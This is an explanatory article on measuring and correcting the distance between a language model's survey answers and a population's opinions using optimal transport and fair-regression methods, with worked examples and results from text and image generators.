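# Matching a language model's opinions to a population's with optimal transport fairness methods

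## Opinion distributions and the distance between them

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort. A distribution is a list of possible values with the share that falls on each, such as the incomes in a city or the answers to a poll. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) presents the subject as a way to compare two distributions by finding how the mass of one should move to form the other. Researchers in machine learning fairness use it to measure how much the distribution of a model's outputs differs between two social groups, and then to remove the difference.

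Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent a divided public poorly if they answer a contested question the same way every time. The tools that align two groups' predicted scores might also align a model's answers with a poll. Whether this is a good idea depends on whose answers serve as the target, how the distance between two opinions is measured, and what harm forcing the match does.

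### From a survey question to a distribution

One of the questions behind Pew Research Center's *Worries, priorities and potential problem-solvers* (2019), a report by an American polling organisation, concerned schools. It asked what priority the federal government should give to raising education spending if it wants to improve life for future generations. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, lists the results: 53.8 percent chose "a top priority", 34.0 percent "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2 percent "a lower priority" and 3.9 percent "should not be done". Those four shares are the opinion distribution of American adults on that question. (They add up to 99.9 because of rounding.)

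In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give each respondent a weight, with all the weights summing to one. An answer's share is the total weight of the respondents who chose that answer. Pollsters set the weights to correct for an unrepresentative sample, so members of underrepresented groups count for more. The same sum over one group's members gives that group's distribution. For example, Pew Research Center found that 66 percent of Democrats called education spending a top priority, compared with 36 percent of Republicans.

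A language model also has an opinion distribution, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues show the model a survey question with lettered options and record the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale these probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution in the same form as the poll's. They leave out the refusal option and compare refusals separately.

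Other researchers ask a question many times and count the answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, put one question to each model 100 times for every type of respondent they wanted it to imitate. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) includes a third approach, which is to ask the model what percentage of people would pick each option. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating results from these methods as interchangeable. None of the methods requires believing that a model holds views. Santurkar and colleagues use "opinions" as shorthand for the views of the people who shaped the model.

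### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching a poll is only one way for a model to respect disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separate three. Under distributional pluralism, a model is as likely to give a certain answer as a stated population is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the group of people who serve as the reference, and the subscripts M and H stand for the model and the humans. Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully takes up whatever perspective someone asks it to take.

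Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three kinds of pluralism with an invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would present the case for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would reason from that priority throughout. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model would produce each position at the matching rate.

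That last property applies to many answers taken together, not to any single answer. On the education question, a perfectly matched model that gives one short answer per conversation would tell roughly one user in 25 that the government should not raise spending at all, and that user would see no other view. A match also does not always mean variety, because where nearly everyone in the population agrees, a faithful model should give the same answer nearly every time.

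Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as crucial where a model stands in for a population, for instance when a researcher tries out a survey before paying for respondents. They also note its drawbacks. The model will often express a common opinion even when it is harmful, and somebody must choose the target population, which is awkward for a general chatbot with users everywhere. For many open-ended questions, it is unclear whether anyone has recorded how often people give each answer. The alternatives also have problems. A badly drawn Overton window produces false balance between strong and weak positions, and steering by broad labels such as nationality can lead to stereotyping. Distributional pluralism is the only one of the three that needs a full set of target frequencies, which is why optimal transport is relevant to it.

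### Couplings, costs and W1

*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a standard textbook, explains the basic problem with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds a certain amount of raw material, each factory needs a certain amount, and a haulier charges a set price per unit for each route. A coupling is a shipping plan, written as a table with a row for each warehouse and a column for each factory. Each entry is the amount shipped along that route, so each row must add up to what its warehouse holds and each column to what its factory needs. The cost of the plan is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the price of its route, and the optimal transport problem is to find the cheapest plan.

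For opinions, the warehouses are the model's answers and the factories are the people's. The price list is the ground metric, the chosen distance between two single answers. In Jo's data, the four education answers are numbered from 1 to 4, so "a top priority" is one step from "an important, but not a top priority" and three steps from "should not be done". Treating these steps as equal is a disputable convention. The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of moving the mass under a ground metric, and W1 is the version in which the cost for each unit of mass is simply the distance it travels.

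Take a model that always answers "a top priority". All its mass sits on answer 1, so only one coupling is possible. 53.8 percent stays put, 34.0 percent moves one step, 8.2 percent moves two and 3.9 percent moves three:

0.340 × 1 + 0.082 × 2 + 0.039 × 3 ≈ 0.62

This plan splits the mass on a single answer among four destinations. A transport map is a stricter kind of plan that sends each starting value to exactly one destination, so no map can turn this model's answers into the public's. A map from the public's answers to the model's does exist, and it sends every answer to answer 1.

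When the answers lie in order on a line, nobody has to search for the cheapest plan. Write F(k) for the share of people who chose answer k or any answer before it, and G(k) for the same cumulative share in the model. With N answers,

W1 = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(N − 1) − G(N − 1)|

If the model has more mass than the public below the border between two neighbouring answers, the surplus has to move one step across it. That surplus equals the gap between the cumulative shares at the border, so adding the gaps over all the borders gives the total distance. For the education question, the public's cumulative shares are 0.538, 0.878 and 0.960, while the model's are all 1. The gaps are 0.462, 0.122 and 0.040, which again add up to about 0.62.

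The largest possible W1 on a scale of N answers is N − 1, which occurs when all the responses in one distribution are at one end and all those in the other are at the opposite end. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum to make questions with different numbers of answers comparable. Here the maximum is 3, so the normalized distance is 0.21.

Czolgowski and Iyasele report a real case on a longer scale. The World Values Survey, an international poll, asks people how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37 percent answered 10 and the other answers were spread widely. The Polish model Bielik-11B, answering as such a man, put 90 percent of its mass on 5. The distance, divided by 9, was 0.365, so the mass would have to move about 3.3 points on average.

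The uncertainty in such a distance depends on how many people were polled in each group. When Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled their respondents at random 1,000 times, the 95 percent confidence interval was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. For the smallest groups, the uncertainty is nearly as large as the gap they found for Bielik.

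Work on fairness often uses W2 instead, which is the square root of the smallest possible total of squared distances. For the model that always picks the first answer, W2 is about 1.01. Squaring gives more weight to long distances, so the 3.9 percent of people at the far end account for roughly a third of the squared total but less than a fifth of W1.

### Measures that ignore the order of answers

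Total variation is the share of mass that must change answer to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. *Computational Optimal Transport* notes that W1 equals total variation when the ground metric sets the distance between any two different answers to 1. Total variation is therefore the natural choice when answers have no order. Jo uses it for questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, because the data don't define a distance between answers like "magazines" and "road signs".

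Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplies each answer's share among people by the logarithm of that share divided by the model's share, and adds up the results. It too ignores the order of the answers, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Swapping the people and the model changes the result.

Santurkar and colleagues rejected both measures for survey questions. Suppose everyone polled answers "a great deal". Both measures then give the same error for a model that always replies "a fair amount" and one that always replies "not at all", although the first is closer to the public's answer. The figures below compare five simple models with the public's answers to the education question and show how much the measures can differ. KL divergence is calculated with natural logarithms.

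| What the model does | W1 | W1 divided by 3 | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "a top priority" | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.46 | infinite |
| Always "important, but not a top priority" | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.66 | infinite |
| Always "a lower priority" | 1.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 | infinite |
| Always "should not be done" | 2.38 | 0.79 | 0.96 | infinite |
| Picks one of the four at random | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

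Total variation hardly separates "a lower priority" from "should not be done", while W1 puts them almost a full step apart. The last row shows a weakness of W1, which ranks a model that always gives the majority answer above one that picks at random. Total variation and KL divergence rank them the other way round. W1 can give a small distance for a model that drops minority answers, as long as the answer it keeps lies near those of most of the public. Anyone who trains or selects a model by W1 alone could therefore reward the uniformity they wanted to reduce.

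Total variation can also be small when a model leaves out a minority's answer entirely. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 percent over three answers and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. Total variation is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten holds. They recommend checking for missing answers alongside any overall distance. *Emulate or Estimate?* reports both total variation and a Wasserstein distance, which, unlike total variation, accounts for the order of the answers.

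### Equal groups and an outside target

The fairness methods were built for a different condition, demographic parity. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) uses a form that requires the distribution of a model's predictions to be independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The most accurate predictor that meets this condition gives every group the same output distribution, which is a kind of average of the groups' own distributions called a Wasserstein barycenter.

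Parity makes the output distributions for different groups equal to one another, whereas opinion matching makes one output distribution equal to a target from outside the model. The model that always answers "a top priority", whichever group it represents, satisfies parity perfectly but is still 0.62 away from the public's distribution.

The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a model answers the education question first as a Democrat and then as a Republican. Parity requires the same share of "a top priority" both times, while fidelity to the poll requires 66 percent and 36 percent. These are 30 points apart, so any common share misses at least one party by 15 points or more. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves more generally that when the true distributions differ between groups, any algorithm that satisfies parity must make a large error on at least one group. A fairness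 researcher may gladly accept that error if past discrimination caused the groups' differences, but it is a mistake in a model meant to report what Democrats and Republicans think.

Matching the public as a whole does not guarantee a match with each group either. The pooled distribution is a mixture of the group distributions, weighted by population share, so errors in different groups can cancel. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still produces option A half the time overall, as the public does. Its total variation distance is zero from the whole population but 0.6 from each group.

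## Fair regression: moving groups to a common distribution

Regression means predicting a number, such as a salary or an exam grade, from facts about a person. If employers have paid women less than men for the same work, a model trained on past salaries will predict lower pay for women. Many predictors satisfy demographic parity, including a useless one that predicts the same salary for everyone. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, by Evgenii Chzhen and four co-authors, identifies which of these predictors changes the original predictions the least.

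### Repairing the data

Researchers applied this idea to a model's inputs before they applied it to its outputs. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proposes changing the inputs because some companies cannot change how they build their models, or would find it too intrusive. The method builds on a 2015 proposal by Feldman and co-authors. If exam scores differ between two groups of applicants, for example, a total repair moves both groups' scores onto one distribution. The repaired score then carries no information about group membership, so any admission rule that uses only that score accepts both groups at the same rate.

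The same work relates fairness to the total variation distance d between the two groups' score distributions, which determines how accurately someone could guess an applicant's group from the score alone. The lowest error rate they can reach, averaged over the two groups, is (1 − d)/2. This falls from 1/2, the same as a coin toss, when d is 0 to zero when d is 1.

A total repair could use any common distribution. Del Barrio and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein barycenter because it minimizes an upper limit on the accuracy a classifier (a model that sorts people into categories) loses through the repair. They treat this limit only as a guideline. For regression, the 2020 theorem gives an exact result instead of an upper limit.

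### The theorem step by step

Take a woman for whom the original model predicts a salary of €40,000. The fair prediction for her takes three steps:

1. Find her rank within her own group. Say that 70 percent of women have a predicted salary at or below hers.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group. Among women it is her own €40,000. Among men, say, it is €50,000.
3. Average these values, weighting each group by its share of the population. If half the population are women, the result is €45,000.

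The man at the same rank among men also gets €45,000. Because this holds at every rank, the two groups end up with the same distribution of predictions. In symbols, for K groups,

g = p_1 Q_1(u) + p_2 Q_2(u) + … + p_K Q_K(u), with u = F_s(f)

Here f is the original prediction for a person in group s, F_s(f) is the share of that group with predictions at or below f, Q_1(u) is the prediction at rank u in group 1, p_1 is group 1's share of the population, and g is the fair prediction.

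No other predictor under parity has a lower mean squared error, the measure Chzhen and colleagues use. They take f to be the best possible prediction without any fairness condition. The error of any predictor is then the noise that nobody could have predicted plus the squared distance from f. The developer can reduce only the second part.

Under parity, every group must end up with the same distribution. For any given common distribution, a group moves the least in squared distance if everyone in it keeps their original order. For example, moving the values 1 and 2 to 4 and 5 gives a total squared distance of 9 + 9 = 18 if they stay in order, and 16 + 4 = 20 if they cross. The smallest possible squared distance, averaged over the group, is the group's squared W2 distance to the common distribution. The best common distribution minimizes the sum of these squared W2 distances, weighted by group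 share, which is the definition of the Wasserstein barycenter.

Keeping people in order also lets the developer solve the problem separately for each rank. At the 70 percent rank, the developer needs the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to €40,000 and €50,000. That number is their weighted mean, which explains the third step.

### Ties and jitter

The theorem assumes that each group's predictions are continuous, so that no single value has a positive share. Suppose instead that 40 percent of women had the same predicted salary. They would be tied across a range of ranks, and the predictions would provide no way to order them within it. Moving them all to one new value would still leave 40 percent of women with the same prediction, and parity would fail if the men's distribution had no matching concentration at that value.

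Chzhen and colleagues get around this by adding a tiny random number, such as one between −0.00001 and 0.00001, to every prediction before ranking, which breaks ties at random. This jitter hardly matters for salaries, because nobody's pay changes noticeably.

The algorithm needs a sample of people from each group but not their true salaries, and it works on any trained model without retraining. It splits each group's sample into two halves, adds jitter and sorts both halves. It uses one half to find a new person's rank and the other to look up the value at that rank. The largest gap between two groups' cumulative shares is on average no more than 6 divided by the square root of n + 1, for any model and data, where n is the size of the smaller group's sample. With 10,000 people, that bound is 0.06.

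### Stopping short of full parity

Full parity can greatly reduce accuracy, so developers often aim for partial parity instead. The usual method, which Feldman and co-authors called geometric repair, moves each value a fixed fraction of the way to its place in the barycenter. Del Barrio and colleagues found that this can achieve almost nothing by their measure of fairness, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions. For example, suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and another's between −11 and −10. Even after every score has moved 95 percent of the way, the two groups do not overlap, so total variation is still 1 and anyone who sees a score can tell which group it came from.

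Random repair moves a person's score to its place in the barycenter with a chosen probability and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If that probability is 95 percent, the total variation distance between the groups' repaired score distributions is at most 0.05. The drawback is that two people in the same group with the same score can get different results by chance.

The choice of distance determines whose predictions a partial repair changes, and by how much. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) derives the best predictor within a limit that the developer sets on the distance between groups. With two groups and squared error, each distance gives a simple rule. A limit on W1 subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank, closing any gap smaller than that amount. A limit on W2 shrinks all gaps by the same proportion. A limit on W∞, the largest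 gap at any rank, reduces only the gaps that exceed the limit.

Suppose the salary gap between two groups is €2,000 in the lowest-paid third, €10,000 in the middle third and €20,000 in the top third. If the developer sets each limit at half the original distance, these gaps remain:

| Limit on | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | €0 | €3,000 | €13,000 |
| W2 | €1,000 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
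| W∞ | €2,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) compares W2 with total variation, using a penalty that grows with the remaining difference between two groups instead of a fixed limit on that difference. Under a penalty on squared W2, everyone's prediction moves a little towards the other group's. Under a total variation penalty, moving two predictions closer doesn't reduce the penalty unless they become identical. The best predictor therefore pairs people across the groups and gives both people in a pair the same prediction if that adds less error than the penalty it avoids. All other pairs keep their original predictions.

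The researchers call the W2 penalty egalitarian, because the whole population shares the burden of reducing inequality. They call the total variation penalty sufficientarian, after the ethical view that what matters is whether people have enough. This penalty gives exact parity to as many people as it can without losing too much accuracy, and leaves full inequality at the extremes. The ethical contrast does not determine which penalty works better in practice. On data about law students' grades and about crime in nearly 2,000 American communities, the W2 penalty gave the better trade-off between accuracy and parity, even when parity was measured in total variation.

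### Who pays for parity

Because the theorem weights each group by its share of the population, a small group's predictions move more than a large group's. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and at some rank its members have a predicted salary of €30,000 against €50,000 for the majority. The fair prediction is €48,000 for both, so the minority moves by €18,000, or 90 percent of the gap, and the majority by €2,000. The split is the same under partial parity. In the solution of Wang and colleagues, each group's share of the movement equals the other group's share of the population, however much of the gap closes.

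This split benefits an underpaid minority. Nine people lose €2,000 each so that one can gain €18,000, and total pay stays the same. If the minority is the higher-scoring group, however, it loses 90 percent of its lead. The argument for this split is that it minimises the mean squared change. Moving both groups to the midpoint of €40,000 would also satisfy parity, but it would raise the mean squared change from 36 to 100, with pay measured in thousands of euros. That argument holds only if every person's error should count equally. A developer who wants every *group* to count equally would choose the midpoint, and the mathematics allows either set of weights.

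A broader criticism is that parity does not distinguish between raising one group and lowering another. An employer can satisfy parity by cutting the majority's pay to the minority's level. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that the field has by default adopted strict egalitarianism, the view that justice depends only on equality, and that enforcing group fairness on this basis causes avoidable harm to everyone involved.

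Moral philosophers have long objected that someone who cares only about equality has to prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off. Mittelstadt and co-authors cite a reply by Campbell Brown, who asks objectors to explain what they mean by calling one thing better than another "in a respect". An egalitarian can accept that levelling down is worse overall and still hold that it is better in respect of equality. Brown's reply defends egalitarianism as a theory of justice, but it doesn't justify an employer cutting anyone's pay.

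The barycenter avoids the worst case because it preserves the groups' weighted average prediction at every rank, so wherever one group's predictions fall, another's rise. The average salary therefore stays the same, but the predictions can still become less accurate, and accuracy matters more when they are supposed to describe people's opinions.

### Three meanings of "group"

In the salary example, every person belongs to a group and receives a number. When a language model answers survey questions, a "group" can be the people asking, the people the model portrays, or the people whose views make up the target, and parity has a different effect in each case.

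We can first apply parity to the people asking. If Democrats and Republicans both ask a chatbot whether the government should spend more on education, parity requires its answers to have the same distribution for both groups. This is a reasonable safeguard against a model that tells users what their own party already thinks. It should apply question by question, though, because the two groups may ask about different things. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in predicting grades. It requires equal distributions only among students of the same underlying ability, and shows that in its causal model this is equivalent to requiring that a student's predictions would have the same distribution had the student belonged to another group. For a chatbot, the question asked would take the place of ability.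 Even then, parity does not determine what the shared distribution should be, so a model that gives everyone the same one-sided answer satisfies it.

If the groups are the people the model portrays, parity conflicts with fidelity to the polls, as the education question showed. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) proves that parity also conflicts with equality of odds, the condition that, among people with the same true answer, the model's predictions do not depend on group. The two cannot both hold if true answers differ between groups and the predictions carry any information about those answers. A simulator of voters that satisfies parity must therefore make different errors about people who hold the same opinion but belong to different parties.

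When the target is made up of the groups' own views, the model produces a single distribution for everyone, so there are no separate outputs to equalize and parity does not apply. The barycenter could still be useful for pooling the groups' opinions into one target, but the mixture is an alternative, obtained by just counting everyone's answers.

### Mixture and barycenter

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the first group, 60 percent answer 1 and 40 percent answer 2. In the second, 40 percent answer 4 and 60 percent answer 5.

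The barycenter follows from the theorem's three steps. Up to the 40 percent rank, the first group's answer is 1 and the second's is 4, which average to 2.5. Between 40 and 60 percent the answers are 1 and 5, with an average of 3. Above 60 percent they are 2 and 5, with an average of 3.5. The table shows the shares in percent:

| | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
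| Second group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Mixture | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| W2 barycenter | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Both pooled distributions have a mean of 3, but the variance is 2.8 for the mixture and 0.2 for the barycenter, so the barycenter makes a deeply divided public look moderate. It puts all its mass on three values that nobody chose, two of which aren't on the questionnaire. Restricting it to whole numbers doesn't help, because one of the best solutions is then to have everyone answer 3.

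The calculation is correct. The barycenter is defined by minimizing the sum of squared distances to the two groups, and its sum is 2.6, against 4.2 for the mixture. Averaging makes sense for salaries, since someone can be paid €45,000. But the average of "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" is a third opinion. It might interest a mediator looking for a compromise, but a model that expressed it would not be giving each answer as often as people do.

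The barycenter represents small groups even less well. If the first group makes up 10 percent of the population, the barycenter's values are 3.7, 4.6 and 4.7, so no disagreement is left. The mixture still has 6 percent at answer 1 and 4 percent at answer 2.

Using W1 does not solve the problem. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) use a W1 barycenter for models that turn a score into a yes or no. They show that W1 equals the expected share of decisions that change when the cut-off is chosen at random, so their barycenter reaches parity with the fewest changed decisions. In the five-point example, the mixture and the W2 barycenter are both 1.6 steps from each group in W1, and no distribution has a lower average distance. W1 therefore does not distinguish the divided public from the moderate one. When two groups differ in size, their W1 barycenter is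 the larger group's distribution, so a majority of 51 percent would determine the entire target.

In the same example, suppose a model already portrays both groups perfectly. Enforcing parity by moving both portrayals to the barycenter would put each 1.6 steps from the truth and benefit neither group. A partial repair also makes the portrayals less accurate, though by less. Moving them halfway to the barycenter shifts 80 percent of each group's answers to values that nobody gave, and the groups still don't overlap. A total variation penalty of suitable size moves the answers at 2 and 4 to 3 and leaves those at 1 and 5 unchanged.

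### Replacing the barycenter with a survey

The transport method can use a target distribution other than the barycenter. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) describes a school that has changed its entrance exam but wants to keep its old cut-off score. To do so, the school moves the new scores onto the distribution of the old ones. Similarly, a developer could move a model's answers onto the distribution of answers in a poll.

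Most of the theorem then no longer applies. The developer still finds an answer's rank among the model's answers and looks up the answer at that rank in the poll. But there is nothing to average, so the formula loses the group shares, and the proof that the result is the best predictor under parity no longer holds. The remaining procedure moves one distribution onto another, keeping the answers in order and changing them as little as possible.

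Ties now become the main difficulty. Almost any set of survey answers consists of ties, and a model that always gives the same answer is one large tie. The model in the education example always says "a top priority", so jitter alone determines the ranks of its responses. The lookup then returns each answer as often as the public gave it, but random draws from the poll would do the same. The repair uses no information from the model in this case, and it doesn't work for a question that nobody has polled. The table can also go out of date. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), which corrects models' answers with survey data, warns that such corrections may need redoing as opinions change.

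A model whose answers vary has more to contribute, and Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested how much in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave language models personas, short descriptions of a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had them answer real surveys in character. For each question, they then shifted the model's pooled answers to match the human distribution, either for the whole public or within each party. When responses that gave the same answer had to be divided among several answers, they were split at random in the proportions set by the optimal coupling. With this method, a persona that leaned further towards agreement than another before the repair never leans less far afterwards.

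The repair corrected the distribution of answers to each question but not the correlations between questions. In the main survey, 622 Americans answered 14 questions on subjects from climate policy to veterans' care. Before the repair, the personas' opinions on unrelated subjects were more strongly correlated than people's, because the personas followed party lines too closely. Matching the personas to the overall public still left these correlations at 1.54 times the human level with the model Qwen3.8-27B and 2.43 times with Gemma-4-26B.

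Bang and colleagues also built a sampler that uses no language model. It draws each answer independently from the survey results for the respondent's party. The table below gives the error in the correlations between questions, after matching within each party. The first row shows the error between two samples of real people, which is about the lowest any simulation could achieve.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
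|---|---|---|
| Two human samples | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Survey table alone, no language model | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary personas, repaired | 1.65 | 2.64 |
| Personas with added individual differences, repaired | 1.68 | 1.84 |

Qwen's ordinary personas did better than the bare survey table, so the model added something. Gemma's did worse, so the relationships it produced between opinions were less accurate than assuming no connection beyond party. The last row shows the researchers' remedy. Before the repair, they gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and some stable departures from the party line. Transport cannot add this structure afterwards because it handles one question at a time.

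Random splitting also makes personas inconsistent, whereas people mostly give the same answer when a pollster asks them again ten days later. On Qwen, the ordinary personas reached only 52 percent of the human level of consistency after the repair, and the sampler reached 13 percent. An attempted correction made each persona favour its likeliest answers more strongly. In 16 of 36 combinations of persona type, survey and model, no amount of this raised consistency to 90 percent of the human level, because the repair added randomness back to match the poll.

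Another option is to leave the answers unchanged and adjust how often each persona is sampled. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) first keeps the personas whose responses are most common among people relative to how common they are among personas. It then uses transport costs to set how often to sample each one. Every answer is still one the model gave in character, so this preserves the relationships between a persona's answers. But reweighting can't produce a minority's answer if no persona ever gives it.

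## Earlier uses on generators of text and images

Two earlier projects applied optimal transport to models that generate text or images, but neither dealt with opinions. One compared the tone of a language model's texts about different people, and the other changed which people appear in an image model's pictures.

### Measuring differences in tone

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write 1,000 continuations of an opening about a friend who is a baker. They then did the same with "accountant" in place of "baker". A sentiment classifier, a program that scores how positive a text is, rated the texts about bakers higher overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the W1 distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13.

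If every text scoring above a cut-off counts as positive, the share of positive texts differs between bakers and accountants by 13 percentage points on average over all cut-offs. Jiang and co-authors used this property of W1 for yes-or-no decisions.

The researchers wrote ten openings for each of three attributes and filled them with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names. Their individual fairness score is the average W1 distance between the results for two versions of the same opening. For the group fairness score, they pool all the texts about one group, such as those with women's names, and measure the W1 distance from the mixture of all groups. If a model's texts are more negative about accountants than about other occupations in one opening and more positive in another, the two differences can cancel out in the pooled texts, but the individual score still counts both. Like demographic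 parity, both scores depend only on differences, so a model whose texts are equally negative about Syria and Denmark gets a perfect score.

### Training the difference away

Huang and co-authors used the transport distance W1 only to measure bias, because using it in training would have meant generating many texts for every pair of prompts, which took too much computation. For training, they used the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt and which determine what it writes next. They swapped a country, occupation or name in the training text and penalized the model for any difference between the two sets of hidden states. In a second version, they first passed the hidden states through a small sentiment classifier, so that mainly differences in tone counted.

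Both versions reduced the bias. When people, rather than a classifier, rated the texts, the second version cut the individual fairness score from 0.333 to 0.056 for designers and accountants, and from 0.291 to 0.155 for Libya and Iceland. These results come from only 50 texts per prompt.

The models remained about as good at predicting ordinary text, but their continuations had less to do with the prompt. The fairness measure does not penalize this, since a model that ignores the occupation entirely gets a perfect score. At the strongest reported settings, the share of the news model's continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9 percent to 1.8 percent with the first version and 2.4 percent with the second. At an even stronger setting, the first version continued prompts about a sheriff and a designer with almost the same irrelevant sentence about "a hiring and replication".

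The measure is still in use, and *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) includes it in langfair, a free software library. In tests of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fairness results varied far more between sets of prompts than between models. A good score on ten fixed openings may therefore be a poor guide to fairness in other uses.

Swapping a word can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the group the word names. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. With this check, they still found clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations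 from short biographies. The same check would show how much of the 0.13 gap between bakers and accountants comes from the occupation.

Recent work on training has moved away from both sentiment and W1. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, use a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people would prefer. They found that ordinary training with a reward model made responses more helpful but increased the differences between responses to prompts that varied only in race or gender. Their best method changes the gendered words in the responses a model wrote for a man, then compares their average reward with that of the responses it wrote for a woman. Penalizing the gap between the two averages slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it.

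Matching averages is a weaker condition than a W1 distance of zero. If a model gave women consistently decent answers, and gave men excellent answers half the time and poor ones the other half, the average rewards could be equal even though the W1 distance was large.

### Assigning portraits to a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, used optimal transport during training. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which turns random noise into an image matching a written prompt. The model showed only older people when asked for the face of a senator. Their method trains the model to match a target distribution that a developer chooses for a trait such as gender.

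Suppose the target is half women and half men, and the model has produced four portraits of engineers. A classifier puts the probability that each shows a woman at 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent. The method draws four labels at random from the target, for example two of "woman" and two of "man", and pairs them with the portraits so that the total distance between the classifier's probabilities and the labels is as small as possible. The "woman" labels therefore go to the first two portraits, which have the highest probabilities of showing a woman.

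Another draw might contain one "woman" label or three, so the method averages over the possible draws. It assigns "woman" to the first portrait if the draw contains at least one "woman" label, which happens 94 percent of the time. It assigns "woman" to the second if there are at least two, which happens 69 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, it assigns "man" to the third portrait 69 percent of the time and to the fourth 94 percent of the time.

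The method then sets a target for each portrait whose most likely label has a high enough probability. The threshold in the gender experiment was 80 percent, so the first portrait should become a woman, the fourth should stay a man, and the middle two have no target in this round. In the batches of 24 that the researchers used, only the middle four would have no target. The training loss penalizes the model when the classifier's prediction for a portrait differs from the portrait's target. A second part of the loss keeps each image close to what the original model would have made from the same noise, and is weaker for portraits that need to change.

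### Results for gender, race and age

The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They used two genders and four broad racial categories, which make eight groups when combined. The table shows the average gap between the shares of any two groups, where 0 means perfect balance.

| Trained to balance | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap across combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
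| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Balancing one trait did not balance the other, and training on race alone slightly widened the gender gap. Some of the remaining gap is due to chance. With 60 images per occupation, as in the gender test, even a perfectly balanced model would have an average gap of about 0.10.

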